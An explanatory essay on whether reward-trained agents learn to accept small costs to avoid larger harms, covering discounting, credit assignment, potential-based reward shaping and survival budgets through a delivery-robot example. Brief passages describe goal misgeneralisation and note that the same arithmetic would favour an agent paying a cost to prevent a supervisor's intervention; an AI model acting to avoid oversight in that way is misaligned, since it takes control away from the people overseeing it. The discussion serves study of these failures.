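# Whether agents trained by reward learn to accept a small cost now to avoid a larger harm later

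## What the question means: prudence, heuristics and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, through numerical rewards. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward after each action. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, in recent years, large language models. Nobody tells the agent which actions are right, so it is an open question whether this training produces prudence, meaning a readiness to accept a small cost now to avoid a larger harm later.

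A delivery robot has a loose wheel. It can stop to tighten the wheel and lose 1 unit of reward, or drive on and lose 20 units when the wheel comes off fifty steps later. Most people would tighten the wheel. Whether a trained agent does so depends first on how its designers weight future rewards.

### Return and the price of delay

An episode is one complete run of the robot's task, from the depot to the last delivery. When it ends, the environment resets and another begins, often many thousands of times. The robot's policy maps what it observes to what it does, and training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually weighted less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the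 sum finite when a task has no fixed end, and it encourages the agent to reach its goals sooner. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent completely myopic.

For the robot, tightening costs 1 at full weight and driving on costs 20 × γ^50. More generally, let c be the cost now, H the later harm, p the probability that the harm occurs if the agent does not pay, and k the delay in steps. Paying then brings the higher expected return when

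γ^k · p · H > c.

The condition assumes that accepting the small loss now removes the later harm entirely and changes nothing else. It also assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning it ranks options only by expected reward, so a certain loss of 20 is equivalent to a 5% chance of losing 400. With p = 1, the robot's case works out as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Weight now of losing 20 in fifty steps | Better choice | Longest delay at which paying 1 is still worthwhile |
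|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | drive on | 28 steps |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | tighten | 58 steps |
| 0.99 | 12.1 | tighten | 298 steps |
| 1 | 20 | tighten | any delay within the episode |

The break-even value of γ is about 0.942. At γ = 0.99, the robot should tighten the wheel even if the chance of losing it is only about 8%. At γ = 0.9, it should drive on, because that maximises the objective its designers gave it. Some imprudence in trained agents therefore comes from correctly optimising a short-sighted objective rather than from a mistake or a failure to learn.

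Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, express the same trade-off in rates and show that it recurs in economics and evolutionary biology. A loss that rises from 1 to 20 over fifty steps grows by about 0.06 per step on a logarithmic scale. The discount rate, −ln γ, is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.105 at γ = 0.9. An agent should put off a loss as long as the loss grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it, though they point out that an agent following this rule can defer a growing loss forever, as with runaway debt. If the robot can tighten the wheel at any of the fifty steps, delay also shrinks the discounted value of the fixed cost of 1, so for any γ between 0 and 1 the robot should wait until the last step at which tightening still works. The harm is then close enough that even a robot with γ = 0.9 should tighten the wheel. The k in the condition must therefore be the delay remaining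 at the last opportunity, and an agent that takes precautions late may be doing so only because it discounts.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) offers one justification for discounting by interpreting γ as the probability, at each step, that the episode continues. On this reading, the robot with γ = 0.9 has about a 0.5% chance of still being in service after fifty steps, so it makes little sense to repair a wheel to prevent a loss that far ahead. But if its designers chose 0.9 for computational convenience and the robot always finishes its round, the agent will still neglect the wheel. Building on Sozou (1998), Fedus and colleagues also show that an agent unsure of the hazard rate, the risk that the episode ends, should discount less steeply over long delays. Under one standard assumption about that uncertainty, the weight after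 t steps is 1/(1 + mt), where m is the average hazard rate. With m = 0.105, the rate that γ = 0.9 implies, the robot's discounted loss is 3.2 instead of 0.10, which makes tightening the wheel worthwhile.

Episode length also matters. If every episode stops at step forty, the loss at step fifty never enters the return, so tightening the wheel only wastes reward, whatever the value of γ.

### Learning from a loss that arrives late

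The condition for accepting the small cost describes what is best for the return, but the agent may not find it. The agent starts with no knowledge of wheels, and its learning algorithm has only a record of observations, actions and rewards. The algorithm must attribute each later reward or harm to some earlier action, a problem called credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and defines it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. In the robot's record, the loss of 20 comes directly after an ordinary driving action that did not cause it. The decision that mattered came fifty steps earlier, with dozens of harmless actions in between.

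Recent systems face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and notes that models acting as agents often take 10 to more than 100 turns before receiving a single reward. If the algorithm spreads that reward evenly across the turns, one wrong call to a software tool at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

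Prevention makes the problem harder still, because the harm it avoids never appears in the record. When the robot tightens the wheel, the record shows a penalty of 1 and then an uneventful journey. We can tell whether tightening helped only by comparing these episodes with ones in which the robot drove on. Zhang proves a related result for such records: if an action always follows some hidden condition and the reward is always the same, the data fit equally well with a world in which the action helps and one in which it does damage. An agent that tightens the wheel every time may therefore be prudent or merely superstitious, and we cannot tell which from its experience alone.

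The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally chooses an action that does not look best. In one simple scheme that Murphy describes, the agent acts at random a tenth of the time, so with two options it takes the apparently worse one 5% of the time. Some of these choices reduce the robot's reward by 20. An agent without a model of its surroundings or help from a designer therefore learns to avoid a harm by experiencing it, usually more than once.

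### Two senses of reward shaping

Designers often add extra reward during training to guide learning towards the behaviour they want the task reward to produce. This is called reward shaping. For instance, a small penalty whenever the wheel wobbles gives the robot a signal long before the loss at step fifty. However, researchers use "reward shaping" in two senses, and a claim that shaping produced prudence means something different in each.

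In the narrow sense, shaping means adding reward to guide learning without changing which policies are best. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the classical arrangement, in which an auxiliary signal speeds up learning while the original objective remains the standard for evaluation. A form of extra reward called potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, and *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the word "shaping" only for that form.

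In the wide sense, shaping means any change to the reward. *ARMS* (2026), on training several agents together, defines it as either adding to the original reward or replacing it, and acknowledges that the learned policy may change even though the main aim is faster learning. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

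At γ = 0.99, the robot's best policy is already to tighten the wheel, and guidance in the narrow sense can help it discover this with fewer lost wheels. At γ = 0.9, the best policy is to drive on, and such guidance cannot change that. A bonus of 0.9 for tightening a loose wheel can just barely change it, because it reduces the net cost to 0.1, slightly less than the discounted later loss. But then the designer has put the prudence into the reward, and it would be misleading to credit the agent with finding it.

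Bonuses of this sort can also cause problems. If the robot earned more than 1 each time it used its spanner, whether or not the wheel was loose, it would gain by repeatedly tightening sound wheels. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish. For example, a robot that earned a little for each step on four good wheels would have a reason to take a longer route.

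### Four ways to arrive at the same choice

Suppose that a robot does tighten its loose wheel, episode after episode. The behaviour alone leaves at least four explanations open.

The simplest form of caution is a rule written by a designer, such as stopping to tighten a wheel that has more than two millimetres of play. The agent does not learn this caution through training, and the rule covers only the problems the designer foresaw.

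A robot that plans by looking ahead instead predicts the consequences of its candidate actions when it has to choose, and picks the best action. Murphy separates algorithms that learn a model of the environment and solve for a policy from algorithms that learn the policy directly. An agent with a model counts as a planner here only if it uses the model to predict consequences when it chooses, since some methods use the model only during training. If a planner learns that the penalty for the wheel is now only 0.5, it can drive on at once, with no further training. But its prudence depends on the quality of its predictions, which may be poor fifty steps ahead.

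A prudent heuristic is a learned rule that takes little computation, accepts a smaller cost now to avoid a larger harm later, and adjusts to the size of the cost and the harm in each situation. Through training, a robot with such a heuristic has acquired something like a tendency to repair small faults that get worse, without computing discounted sums of future reward. For example, it tightens a loose battery connector or rests an overheating motor, but stops doing so when the repair would cost more than the breakdown.

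A learned shortcut is a response to a cue that coincided with reward in training. For example, the robot might have learned to reach for the spanner when it heard a squeak, because every loose wheel in training squeaked. The robot would then keep driving when a wheel came loose silently, and when it passed a squeaking door it would stop to tighten a wheel that was already tight.

The boundary between the last two is not sharp. A heuristic also relies on cues, and one that handles ten kinds of fault may still fail on the eleventh. The difference is probably one of degree, in how far the surroundings can change before the cue stops predicting the consequence.

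The distinction matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because all four robots can look equally careful in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example of the general problem, in which an agent trains on labels that are always correct. The agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label that a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on material that would fool the engineer. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps competently pursuing a goal that earned high reward in training but no longer does so elsewhere. In the standard example, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells, an agent was trained on a video game whose coin always lay at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent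 ignored it and ran to the end.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that ordinary performance reveals little about which goal an agent has learned. In two of its three environments, agents trained with every method and on every mixture of levels achieved high return on levels where the true goal and a substitute goal called for the same behaviour. The same was true in the third, except in one setting where training had never included such levels. Only levels where the two goals conflicted showed which one an agent had learned. The agents that failed on those levels were still skilled enough to pursue the substitute goal, although training had never rewarded it for its own sake.

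Learned shortcuts are a wider category than goal misgeneralisation, because a shortcut need not be a goal. The squeak-driven robot, for example, may have only a reflex. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the field as lacking a predictive understanding of how these behaviours arise, so researchers cannot yet reliably say in advance what an agent will do. High return in training does not show which of the four explains an agent's behaviour. Finding out requires tests that separate the cue from the consequence.

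### Harm to the return and harm to people

In the condition for accepting the cost, H is the loss in the agent's return, which need not involve harm to anybody. Suppose the robot's wheel comes off and hits a passer-by, but the reward penalizes only late deliveries. The robot may still learn to tighten its wheels, because losing one makes it late, and an observer could easily mistake this for concern about passers-by. If the wheel is sure to come off only after the last delivery, when the episode has ended, neither the lost wheel nor the injury reduces the return, so the robot has no reason to stop and tighten it.

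The same arithmetic can also make prudence harmful to people. If a supervisor's intervention interrupts the round and makes the robot lose 20, the condition favours giving up 1 to prevent it, just as it favours giving up 1 to keep the wheel. Murphy cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's extreme case of an agent that earns reward for making paper clips and turns the whole world into a factory, because its user forgot to rule out killing people.

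*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* distinguishes goal misspecification, a fault in the reward, from goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even when the reward is perfect. A test for shortcuts checks only for misgeneralisation. An agent with a genuine prudent heuristic, one that responds to the stakes even in new situations, could pass the test and still protect the wrong thing, because its reward defines those stakes. One agent can also have both faults. For example, the designers might leave passers-by out of the robot's reward, and the robot might also learn to listen for squeaks as a shortcut.

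## What reward shaping can and cannot change: the mathematics

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes this case and gives a numerical example. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back give a total reward of 1. An agent that does not discount future rewards therefore gets more by repeating these steps forever than by reaching the goal for a reward of 100. The solution is to subtract as much for a step back as is added for a step forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into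 a theorem about which added rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, the standard model of a reinforcement learning task. Such a process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each move, and a discount factor γ. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number. For each move from a state s to a state s′ the agent then receives, on top of the task reward,

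F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This addition does not change which policies are optimal, even if Φ is a poor guide to the task.

To prove it, take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and discount each added reward back to the start. Step t contributes γ^(t+1)·Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γ^t·Φ(sₜ). The first part of each step's contribution cancels the second part of the next step's, and only the two ends of the chain survive:

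total added reward = γ^n·Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The first term disappears if Φ is zero in the state where the episode ends. It also disappears in a task that never ends if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, because γ^n then shrinks towards zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to the return of every policy from that start, so the ranking of policies does not change. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal for the same reason. For γ = 1, he also requires that every policy eventually reach an end state that yields no further reward, and that Φ be zero there.

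The argument also applies from any later state. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between the actions' values stay the same.

### A warning for the loose wheel

Suppose the delivery robot has one chance to tighten its wheel. It loses 1 unit of reward if it does, and 20 units fifty steps later, when the wheel comes off, if it doesn't. Its designer sets Φ = −5 in every state where the robot has skipped the repair and is driving on the loose wheel, and Φ = 0 everywhere else, including the moment of choice. At γ = 0.9, the shaping reward for driving on is 0.9 × (−5) − 0 = −4.5 on the first step, 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = +0.5 on each of the next forty-nine steps, and +5 on the step when the wheel comes off. Discounted to the moment of choice, the forty-nine steps add 4.47 and the last step adds 0.03, which exactly offsets the initial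 −4.5. Driving on still loses 0.10 in discounted reward and tightening still loses 1, so the robot's best policy is still to drive on.

Shaping changes how soon the agent receives a signal of the coming loss. Many agents learn by Q-learning. For each action in each state, they keep an estimate of the return, called the Q-value, and after every step they revise it using the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose all estimates start at zero and each revision completely replaces the old estimate. Without shaping, the loss of 20 moves back by one state per episode and first reaches the estimate at the moment of choice on the fifty-first trip with a loose wheel. With shaping, that estimate falls to −4.5 on the first trip.

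At γ = 0.99 the immediate signal is −4.95, which correctly favours tightening. The shaped robot learns to prefer tightening after losing one wheel, while the unshaped robot has to lose fifty-one. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) give a similar example from a standard exercise in which a cart must balance a pole. If the designer penalises only crashes, all other states look alike to the agent until the penalty has propagated back to them. A potential that falls as the pole leans gives the agent earlier evidence that tipping over is bad.

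At γ = 0.9, however, the warning at first makes driving on look worse than tightening the wheel, when it is actually better. As the +0.5 rewards feed back, the estimate for driving on rises from −4.5 to −4.05 on the second trip and passes −1 on the sixteenth. A robot that takes the worse-looking option 5% of the time needs around 300 episodes to get that far. Until then it tightens its wheel almost every time, so if training stops early, the robot will keep a precaution that further training would have removed. Policy invariance applies only to optimal policies, and a learner may be far from optimal when its training stops.

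### Where the episode stops

The leftover term γ^n·Φ(sₙ) causes problems in practice because most training runs consist of episodes that end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states. The first yields a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second yields a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the final step is worth 1,000γ if it leads to the first state and 100 + 10γ if it leads to the second, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the final step, but the sum then ends in the potential of the second-to-last state, which can cause the same problem. In the 2017 paper, he instead sets the potential to zero in whichever state an episode stops, even if only a time limit stopped it. The same state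 can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

If the robot's episodes stop at step forty, before the wheel comes off, its best policy is to drive on. But if the designer forgets Grześ's correction and γ = 0.99, driving on adds −5 × 0.99^40, or about −3.3, to the robot's total reward, and tightening becomes the better choice. The robot is then careful only because of the designer's error, and it would be just as careful about a wheel that was never going to come off.

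The same error is easy to miss in recent work. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's ratings of an agent's progress as the potential, so that mistaken ratings cannot change which policy is best. Their proof covers tasks that never end. They also test a three-state task with four potentials, one of them up to twenty times larger than the task reward, and the best policy stays the same with all four. But when they set Φ = 1 everywhere, the value of the best policy drops by only 0.19, from 0.90 to 0.71, whereas complete cancellation would have lowered it by 1. This is consistent with an episode that stops after two steps and keeps its final potential, which adds back 0.9² = 0.81. In that case, a potential of −20 in the final state and 0 elsewhere would make finishing worth −15.3, and the agent would do better to stay put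 forever, which is worth −1. In tasks that end, the best policy is therefore safe from any mistake in the ratings only if the designer sets the final potential to zero.

### Shaping that changes the best policy

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment. Parr states that for every shaping reward that does not come from a potential, there is some environment in which it changes the optimal policy. In a particular environment, it may have no such effect. For example, a bonus of 0.5 for tightening a loose wheel does not come from a potential, but at γ = 0.9 it doesn't change the robot's choice, because tightening still has a net reward of −0.5 and the discounted later loss is only 0.10. If the wheel comes off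 after thirty steps instead, the discounted loss is 0.85, so the robot drives on without the bonus but stops to tighten the wheel with it. A designer who knows the environment well can therefore safely use a wider range of additions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of each particular task.

A flat penalty of −5 for skipping the repair shows how a change in reward can affect whether the robot acts prudently. The penalty is the same size as the potential, but the robot never gets it back. The table compares the return from driving on with the return of −1 from tightening.

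| Reward | Wheel will come off, γ = 0.9 | Wheel will come off, γ = 0.99 | Wheel would have held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | −0.10: drive on | −12.1: tighten | 0: drive on |
| With potential of −5 | −0.10: drive on | −12.1: tighten | 0: drive on |
| With flat penalty of −5 | −5.10: tighten | −17.1: tighten | −5: tighten |

The flat penalty makes the short-sighted robot take care of its wheel, but it also makes every robot repair wheels that need no repair, because the designer penalized skipping a repair whether or not skipping it leads to harm. Potential-based shaping can help a robot learn prudence faster only where prudence is already the robot's optimal policy.

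Parr mentions that designers sometimes leave the discount out of the shaping reward and use only the change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). With γ = 0.9, the robot then receives −5 immediately, nothing while it waits, and +5 after fifty steps, which discounting reduces to 0.03. The total is −4.97, almost exactly the same as the flat penalty.

It is also unclear how often designers use the safe form. According to Parr, everybody changed how they shaped rewards after the 1999 paper. Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, write that practitioners rarely use the safe form and mostly craft rewards by hand, which risks bias. The second account fits the rewards that language models now write. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* studies such rewards and does not claim invariance for them, noting that even a bonus given only once can change which route an agent prefers. On a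 small map with lava, agents with first-draft rewards of this kind succeeded less often than agents without them.

### How large a penalty must be

A designer who does want to change the best policy has to choose a size, and the answer depends on where the penalty sits. If it falls on the choice to skip the repair, it must make up the difference between the cost of the precaution and the discounted expected harm:

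penalty > c − γ^k · p · H.

For the robot at γ = 0.9, the minimum penalty is 0.90. The penalty must also stay below 1, the cost of the repair, so that the robot leaves alone the wheels that will hold. Any penalty between 0.90 and 1 makes the robot tighten failing wheels and ignore sound ones, assuming it can tell them apart. The width of this range equals the discounted expected harm, so the designer must set the penalty more precisely for a more short-sighted agent.

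The designer can instead enlarge the penalty for the harm. The requirement is then

H > c / (γ^k · p).

At γ = 0.9, the penalty for losing a wheel must be raised from 20 to more than 194 before the robot will stop for a loose wheel, and to more than 1,940 if only one loose wheel in ten comes off. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of about 1.65 is enough if the loss is certain. Because the penalty applies only when a wheel is lost, the robot still drives on when a fault would do no harm. But a large penalty can make it stop for faults that are very unlikely to do harm. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 2,000, the robot will stop for any fault with more than about a 1 in 1,200 chance of losing it a wheel, compared with a threshold of about 8% under the original penalty of 20.

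The second calculation extends to whole policies. Let V be a policy's return before the penalty and D the discounted number of harms it can expect. Call the policy with the lowest D the safe one, taking the one with the highest return if several tie. For the safe policy to be optimal, the penalty per harm must be at least

(V_other − V_safe) / (D_other − D_safe)

for every policy that causes more harm. A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so the largest of these ratios is a finite number, and it is the smallest penalty that works. It grows when the dangerous policy earns much more, and also when the dangerous policy is only slightly more dangerous. In the robot's case the numerator is 1 and the denominator 0.9^50, which gives the 194 again.

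To use this formula, the designer must know the returns and risks of policies in advance, which is usually what training was meant to discover. The full penalty must also count toward the agent's return, so it has little effect when something caps the agent's losses. No penalty can remove the risk that the safest available policy still carries.

### Shaping as a starting estimate

Potential-based shaping leaves the goal of learning untouched, and its effect on a Q-learner is equivalent to changing the learner's initial Q-values. Wiewiora (2003) showed this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* by comparing two Q-learners. One receives shaping rewards from a potential Φ. The other receives none, but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values in each state s. Wiewiora proved by induction that if both go through the same experiences, they make the same revisions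 at every step, so their Q-values in a state always differ by Φ(s). Since this difference is the same for all actions, any rule that chooses by comparing Q-values within a state gives both learners the same choice probabilities. Nearly all rules in common use are of this sort, including ε-greedy, which acts at random a fixed share of the time.

The robot example confirms this. If an unshaped robot starts with an estimate of −5 for driving on a loose wheel, its first trip changes its estimate for skipping the repair to 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, the same figure as before. The warning is therefore an initial estimate that the designer sets before training and that experience can overwrite.

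An agent can correct the bias that shaping gives its initial estimates only through experience. Suppose a robot never explores and always takes the option with the higher estimate. After one trip on a loose wheel and one repair, its estimates are −4.5 for driving on a loose wheel and −1 for tightening it. From then on it always tightens, even at γ = 0.9 and even if every loose wheel would have held, because it never again drives on a loose wheel and so never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate. Potential-based shaping can therefore produce lasting caution that the return does not support. The optimal policy is unchanged, but the robot stops short of learning it. Shaping can also cause the opposite error. If the potential is too high in a dangerous state, the robot goes there repeatedly until its estimate comes down.

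Wiewiora warns, citing earlier work, that when an agent must reach a goal, starting estimates below the true values can make the time to find it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In environments without chance, the time grows only polynomially if the estimates are too high. A potential that marks dangers produces low estimates, so if a designer marks too many, the agent may avoid the harm but never find the goal. The equivalence between shaping and starting values holds for Q-learning and related methods that store a separate value for each state. Wiewiora left a careful analysis of continuous states to later research.

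### How much faster learning becomes

The best potential would be the optimal value function V*, the highest return attainable from each state. Klassen observes that with Φ = V* the shaped task has an optimal value of zero everywhere. The average shaped reward for an action then equals its long-run value minus that of the best action, which is zero for the best action and negative for all others. At γ = 0.99, the robot would immediately receive 0 for tightening or −11.1 for driving on, so even an agent that considered only the immediate reward would choose correctly. But a designer who could write down V* would not need to train an agent, a circularity that *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* also points out. In practice, designers use rough estimates. For a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the expected number of moves to the goal by dividing the remaining distance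 by 0.8.

It is harder to determine how much a rough estimate helps than whether it is safe, and Bahrpeyma notes that theoretical answers to the first question exist only for particular constructions. Gupta and colleagues analyze one of these. Their tasks have a fixed number of steps and rewards between 0 and 1, and the designer supplies a guess at the value of each state. The true value is never more than β times the guess. The learning algorithm uses the guess to scale its bonus for rarely tried actions, so that promising states get more exploration, and it caps its own value estimates at β times the guess. If the cap shows that an action cannot match the best alternative, the agent soon stops taking that action and stops visiting every state it could reach only through such actions.

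The result concerns regret, the total return lost while learning compared with acting optimally from the start. Regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes for states that the guess rules out, but roughly with the square root of that number for the rest, as it would without the guess. In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze, and a good guess lets it ignore the half without the goal.

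This saving matters for prudence. If the designers can say that a round on a loose wheel is worth at most half a normal one, the robot can give up on loose wheels after a few trips, without learning what happens to them on every street in town. The guarantee depends on the cap being true. If a loose wheel is in fact harmless, the cap is too low and the robot may abandon a good option. The result does not carry over directly to ordinary shaping, because Gupta and colleagues use the guess in the exploration bonus and the cap, and never add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward.

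### Paying to find out

An agent can also accept a small cost to gain information, rather than to prevent the harm directly. Suppose one loose wheel in ten will come off, the robot cannot tell which, and an inspection costs 0.2. At γ = 0.99, driving on costs 1.21 on average and tightening every time costs 1. Inspecting first and tightening only the bad wheels costs 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3 on average, the lowest of the three. But the inspection prevents nothing by itself, so for a learner that has not discovered how to use the result, inspecting only adds a loss of 0.2.

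*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) extends the theory to this case by treating learning itself as a decision process, whose states combine the agent's physical situation with everything it has observed so far. The value of such a state has two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical situation is worth given only the agent's initial beliefs, which is low, for instance, at the edge of an icy cliff. The value of information is the extra return that the observations make possible. In the paper's example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that it can safely eat. It can crawl to a nearby bush for a penalty of 5, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the bush is the better food source. If γ is high enough, the trip is worthwhile, because the caterpillar can feed on the bush from then on if it is better and return to the weed if it is not. If γ is low, the optimal learner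 stays on the weed and never learns whether the bush is better. Short-sightedness therefore discourages inspection as well as repair.

Their analysis classifies added rewards by the part of the value they signal. A penalty for bending a robot's joints too far corrects initial estimates that are too optimistic about risky states. Novelty bonuses signal the value of information, but they go wrong when novel observations aren't useful. For example, an agent rewarded for surprising observations may keep watching a television that changes channels at random. A reward for avoiding surprise can keep an agent out of dangerous places, but in a safe environment it can leave the agent staring at a wall.

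The remedy has the same form as before, but the potential may now depend on the whole history of observations. If the delivery robot received a flat bonus for each inspection, it would inspect the same wheel repeatedly. With γ = 0.99, a potential that rises by 1 when the robot learns the wheel's condition adds 0.99 to the reward for the first look and subtracts 0.01 on each later step. Looking again brings no further bonus because the robot learns nothing new.

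Lidayan and colleagues prove that such potentials preserve the optimal learning algorithm when an outer loop trains learning algorithms over many tasks. They also prove that in ordinary training, if the potential is bounded and never falls as experience accumulates, the agent cannot settle on a policy that maximises the shaped return at the expense of the real one. In an experiment with ten pulls on two slot machines, which paid out 10% and 90% of the time, a potential of this kind helped the outer loop find an optimal strategy. The proofs are stronger evidence than this experiment, which was very small and involved no danger.

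### The same signal given to people

Lieder, Callaway and colleagues used shaping to teach people to make far-sighted choices in *A cognitive tutor for helping people overcome present bias*. Participants planned routes on a screen. Each route had three steps with hidden gains or losses of up to $4 on the first step, $8 on the second and $48 on the third, and participants could uncover any one of them for $1. The sensible strategy is to uncover the third step first. Among participants without a tutor, 38% began with a short-sighted strategy, in which they looked only at first steps.

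The tutor scored each click by its long-run value minus that of the best available click, which is the same quantity that shaping with V* as the potential would produce. After a poor click, the tutor highlighted what the best strategy would have done and made the participant wait, with longer waits for worse clicks. After training, tutored participants earned $36.2 per trial, compared with $24.6 for those who had practised alone. The share using the far-sighted strategy reached 51% with the tutor and 26% without.

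In a second experiment, the advantage carried over to a five-step task with a different story ($37.4 against $27.4). In a third, it reportedly lasted for a day, but the printed averages, $39.9 and $39.1, are too close to fit the very strong statistical result beside them, and one of them is probably a misprint. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the analysis of the first three experiments also seems to have treated each trial as independent, although about fifty people per group supplied many trials each. This would overstate the certainty of the results.

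The shaping signal alone probably does not explain the results. Participants always received the waiting times together with the hints, and in a fourth experiment people who read about the strategy and watched a video of it did as well as people who read about it and practised with the tutor. The new task also kept the largest stakes at the end of the route, so someone who had only learned to click on the last step would have passed. The experiments are weak evidence about agents that start from nothing, because they tested a decision aid on people who already had language and a lifetime of planning experience. They do illustrate what the mathematics requires, since the tutor could give immediate feedback about distant consequences only because the researchers had solved the task beforehand.

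## When caution pays although only expected reward counts

Caution can also arise from the way a run ends, without any added bonus or penalty. Suppose that when the delivery robot's wheel comes off, the robot stops for good and misses its remaining deliveries, instead of losing a fixed 20 units. The harm H in the condition for taking the precaution is then the reward the robot could still have earned, which is a lot in the morning and almost nothing just before the last delivery. The robot should therefore stop for the repair early in the day but drive on late in the day, even though the reward and the loose wheel are the same.

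*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for agents whose rewards also keep them running.

### A budget that can run out

The agent starts with a budget b. At each of T steps it picks an action, the action produces an outcome, and the outcome's reward R raises or lowers the budget. If a loss is at least as large as the budget, the budget drops to zero and the agent stops for good. It earns nothing more, but it also owes nothing for the part of the loss that the budget could not cover. The reward it actually records is therefore

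max(−b, R).

Economists call this protection limited liability. If a company fails with huge debts, its shareholders lose only what they invested, and its creditors bear the remaining losses.

The model suits rewards that measure a real stock, such as money, energy or a customer's patience. The agent maximises the expected sum of its capped rewards over the T steps, without discounting. This objective is risk-neutral, so any caution or recklessness in the agent's choices comes from the cap and from the rule that ends the run.

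Let v_t(b) be the reward that an agent with budget b can expect from step t onwards under a given policy. If the loss at step t is smaller than the budget, the agent collects R and carries on with b + R. Otherwise it records −b and has no future. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

v_t(b) = P(R > −b) · E[R + v_{t+1}(b + R) | R > −b] − b · P(R ≤ −b).

Jarne Ornia and colleagues then gather the immediate rewards into one term and the future into another:

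v_t(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ_{b′>0} P(b′ | b) · v_{t+1}(b′).

The capped-loss term, E[max(−b, R)], favours risk because gains count in full while losses beyond b are not counted. The survival term, the sum over the possible next budgets b′, favours caution. It leaves out b′ = 0, so an action that may empty the budget loses part of the expected future value. If the future is worth v whatever the budget, raising the chance of survival by β is worth a sacrifice of up to β·v. This is the same condition as for tightening the wheel, with the lost future as the harm.

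### An assistant with an impatient user

In the paper's main example, the agent is an AI assistant and its budget is its user's accumulated satisfaction. A very dissatisfied user counts as −100, a dissatisfied one as −20, a neutral one as 1 and a satisfied one as 10. The user closes the conversation when the budget reaches zero. The assistant knows how likely each outcome is.

| Action | Outcomes | Expected reward | Capped reward at budget 10 | Chance of ending the conversation at budget 10 |
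|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 | 10% |
| Extreme, very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 | 5% |

With a budget of 10 and one step left, the assistant gives the extreme answer, the only action that can produce the −100. With the cap, both bad outcomes count as −10, so only how often they happen matters, and the extreme answer goes wrong half as often as the moderate one. As the budget grows, more of the −100 counts. At a budget of 50, the capped value of the extreme answer falls to 9.5 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, equal to that of the moderate answer. Above 50, the moderate answer is better.

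At the last step, an assistant with a budget of 10 can expect to gain 9 more, while one with a budget of 50 can expect only 7. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the value of further play at this step never rises with the budget, because an agent with a larger budget has more to lose.

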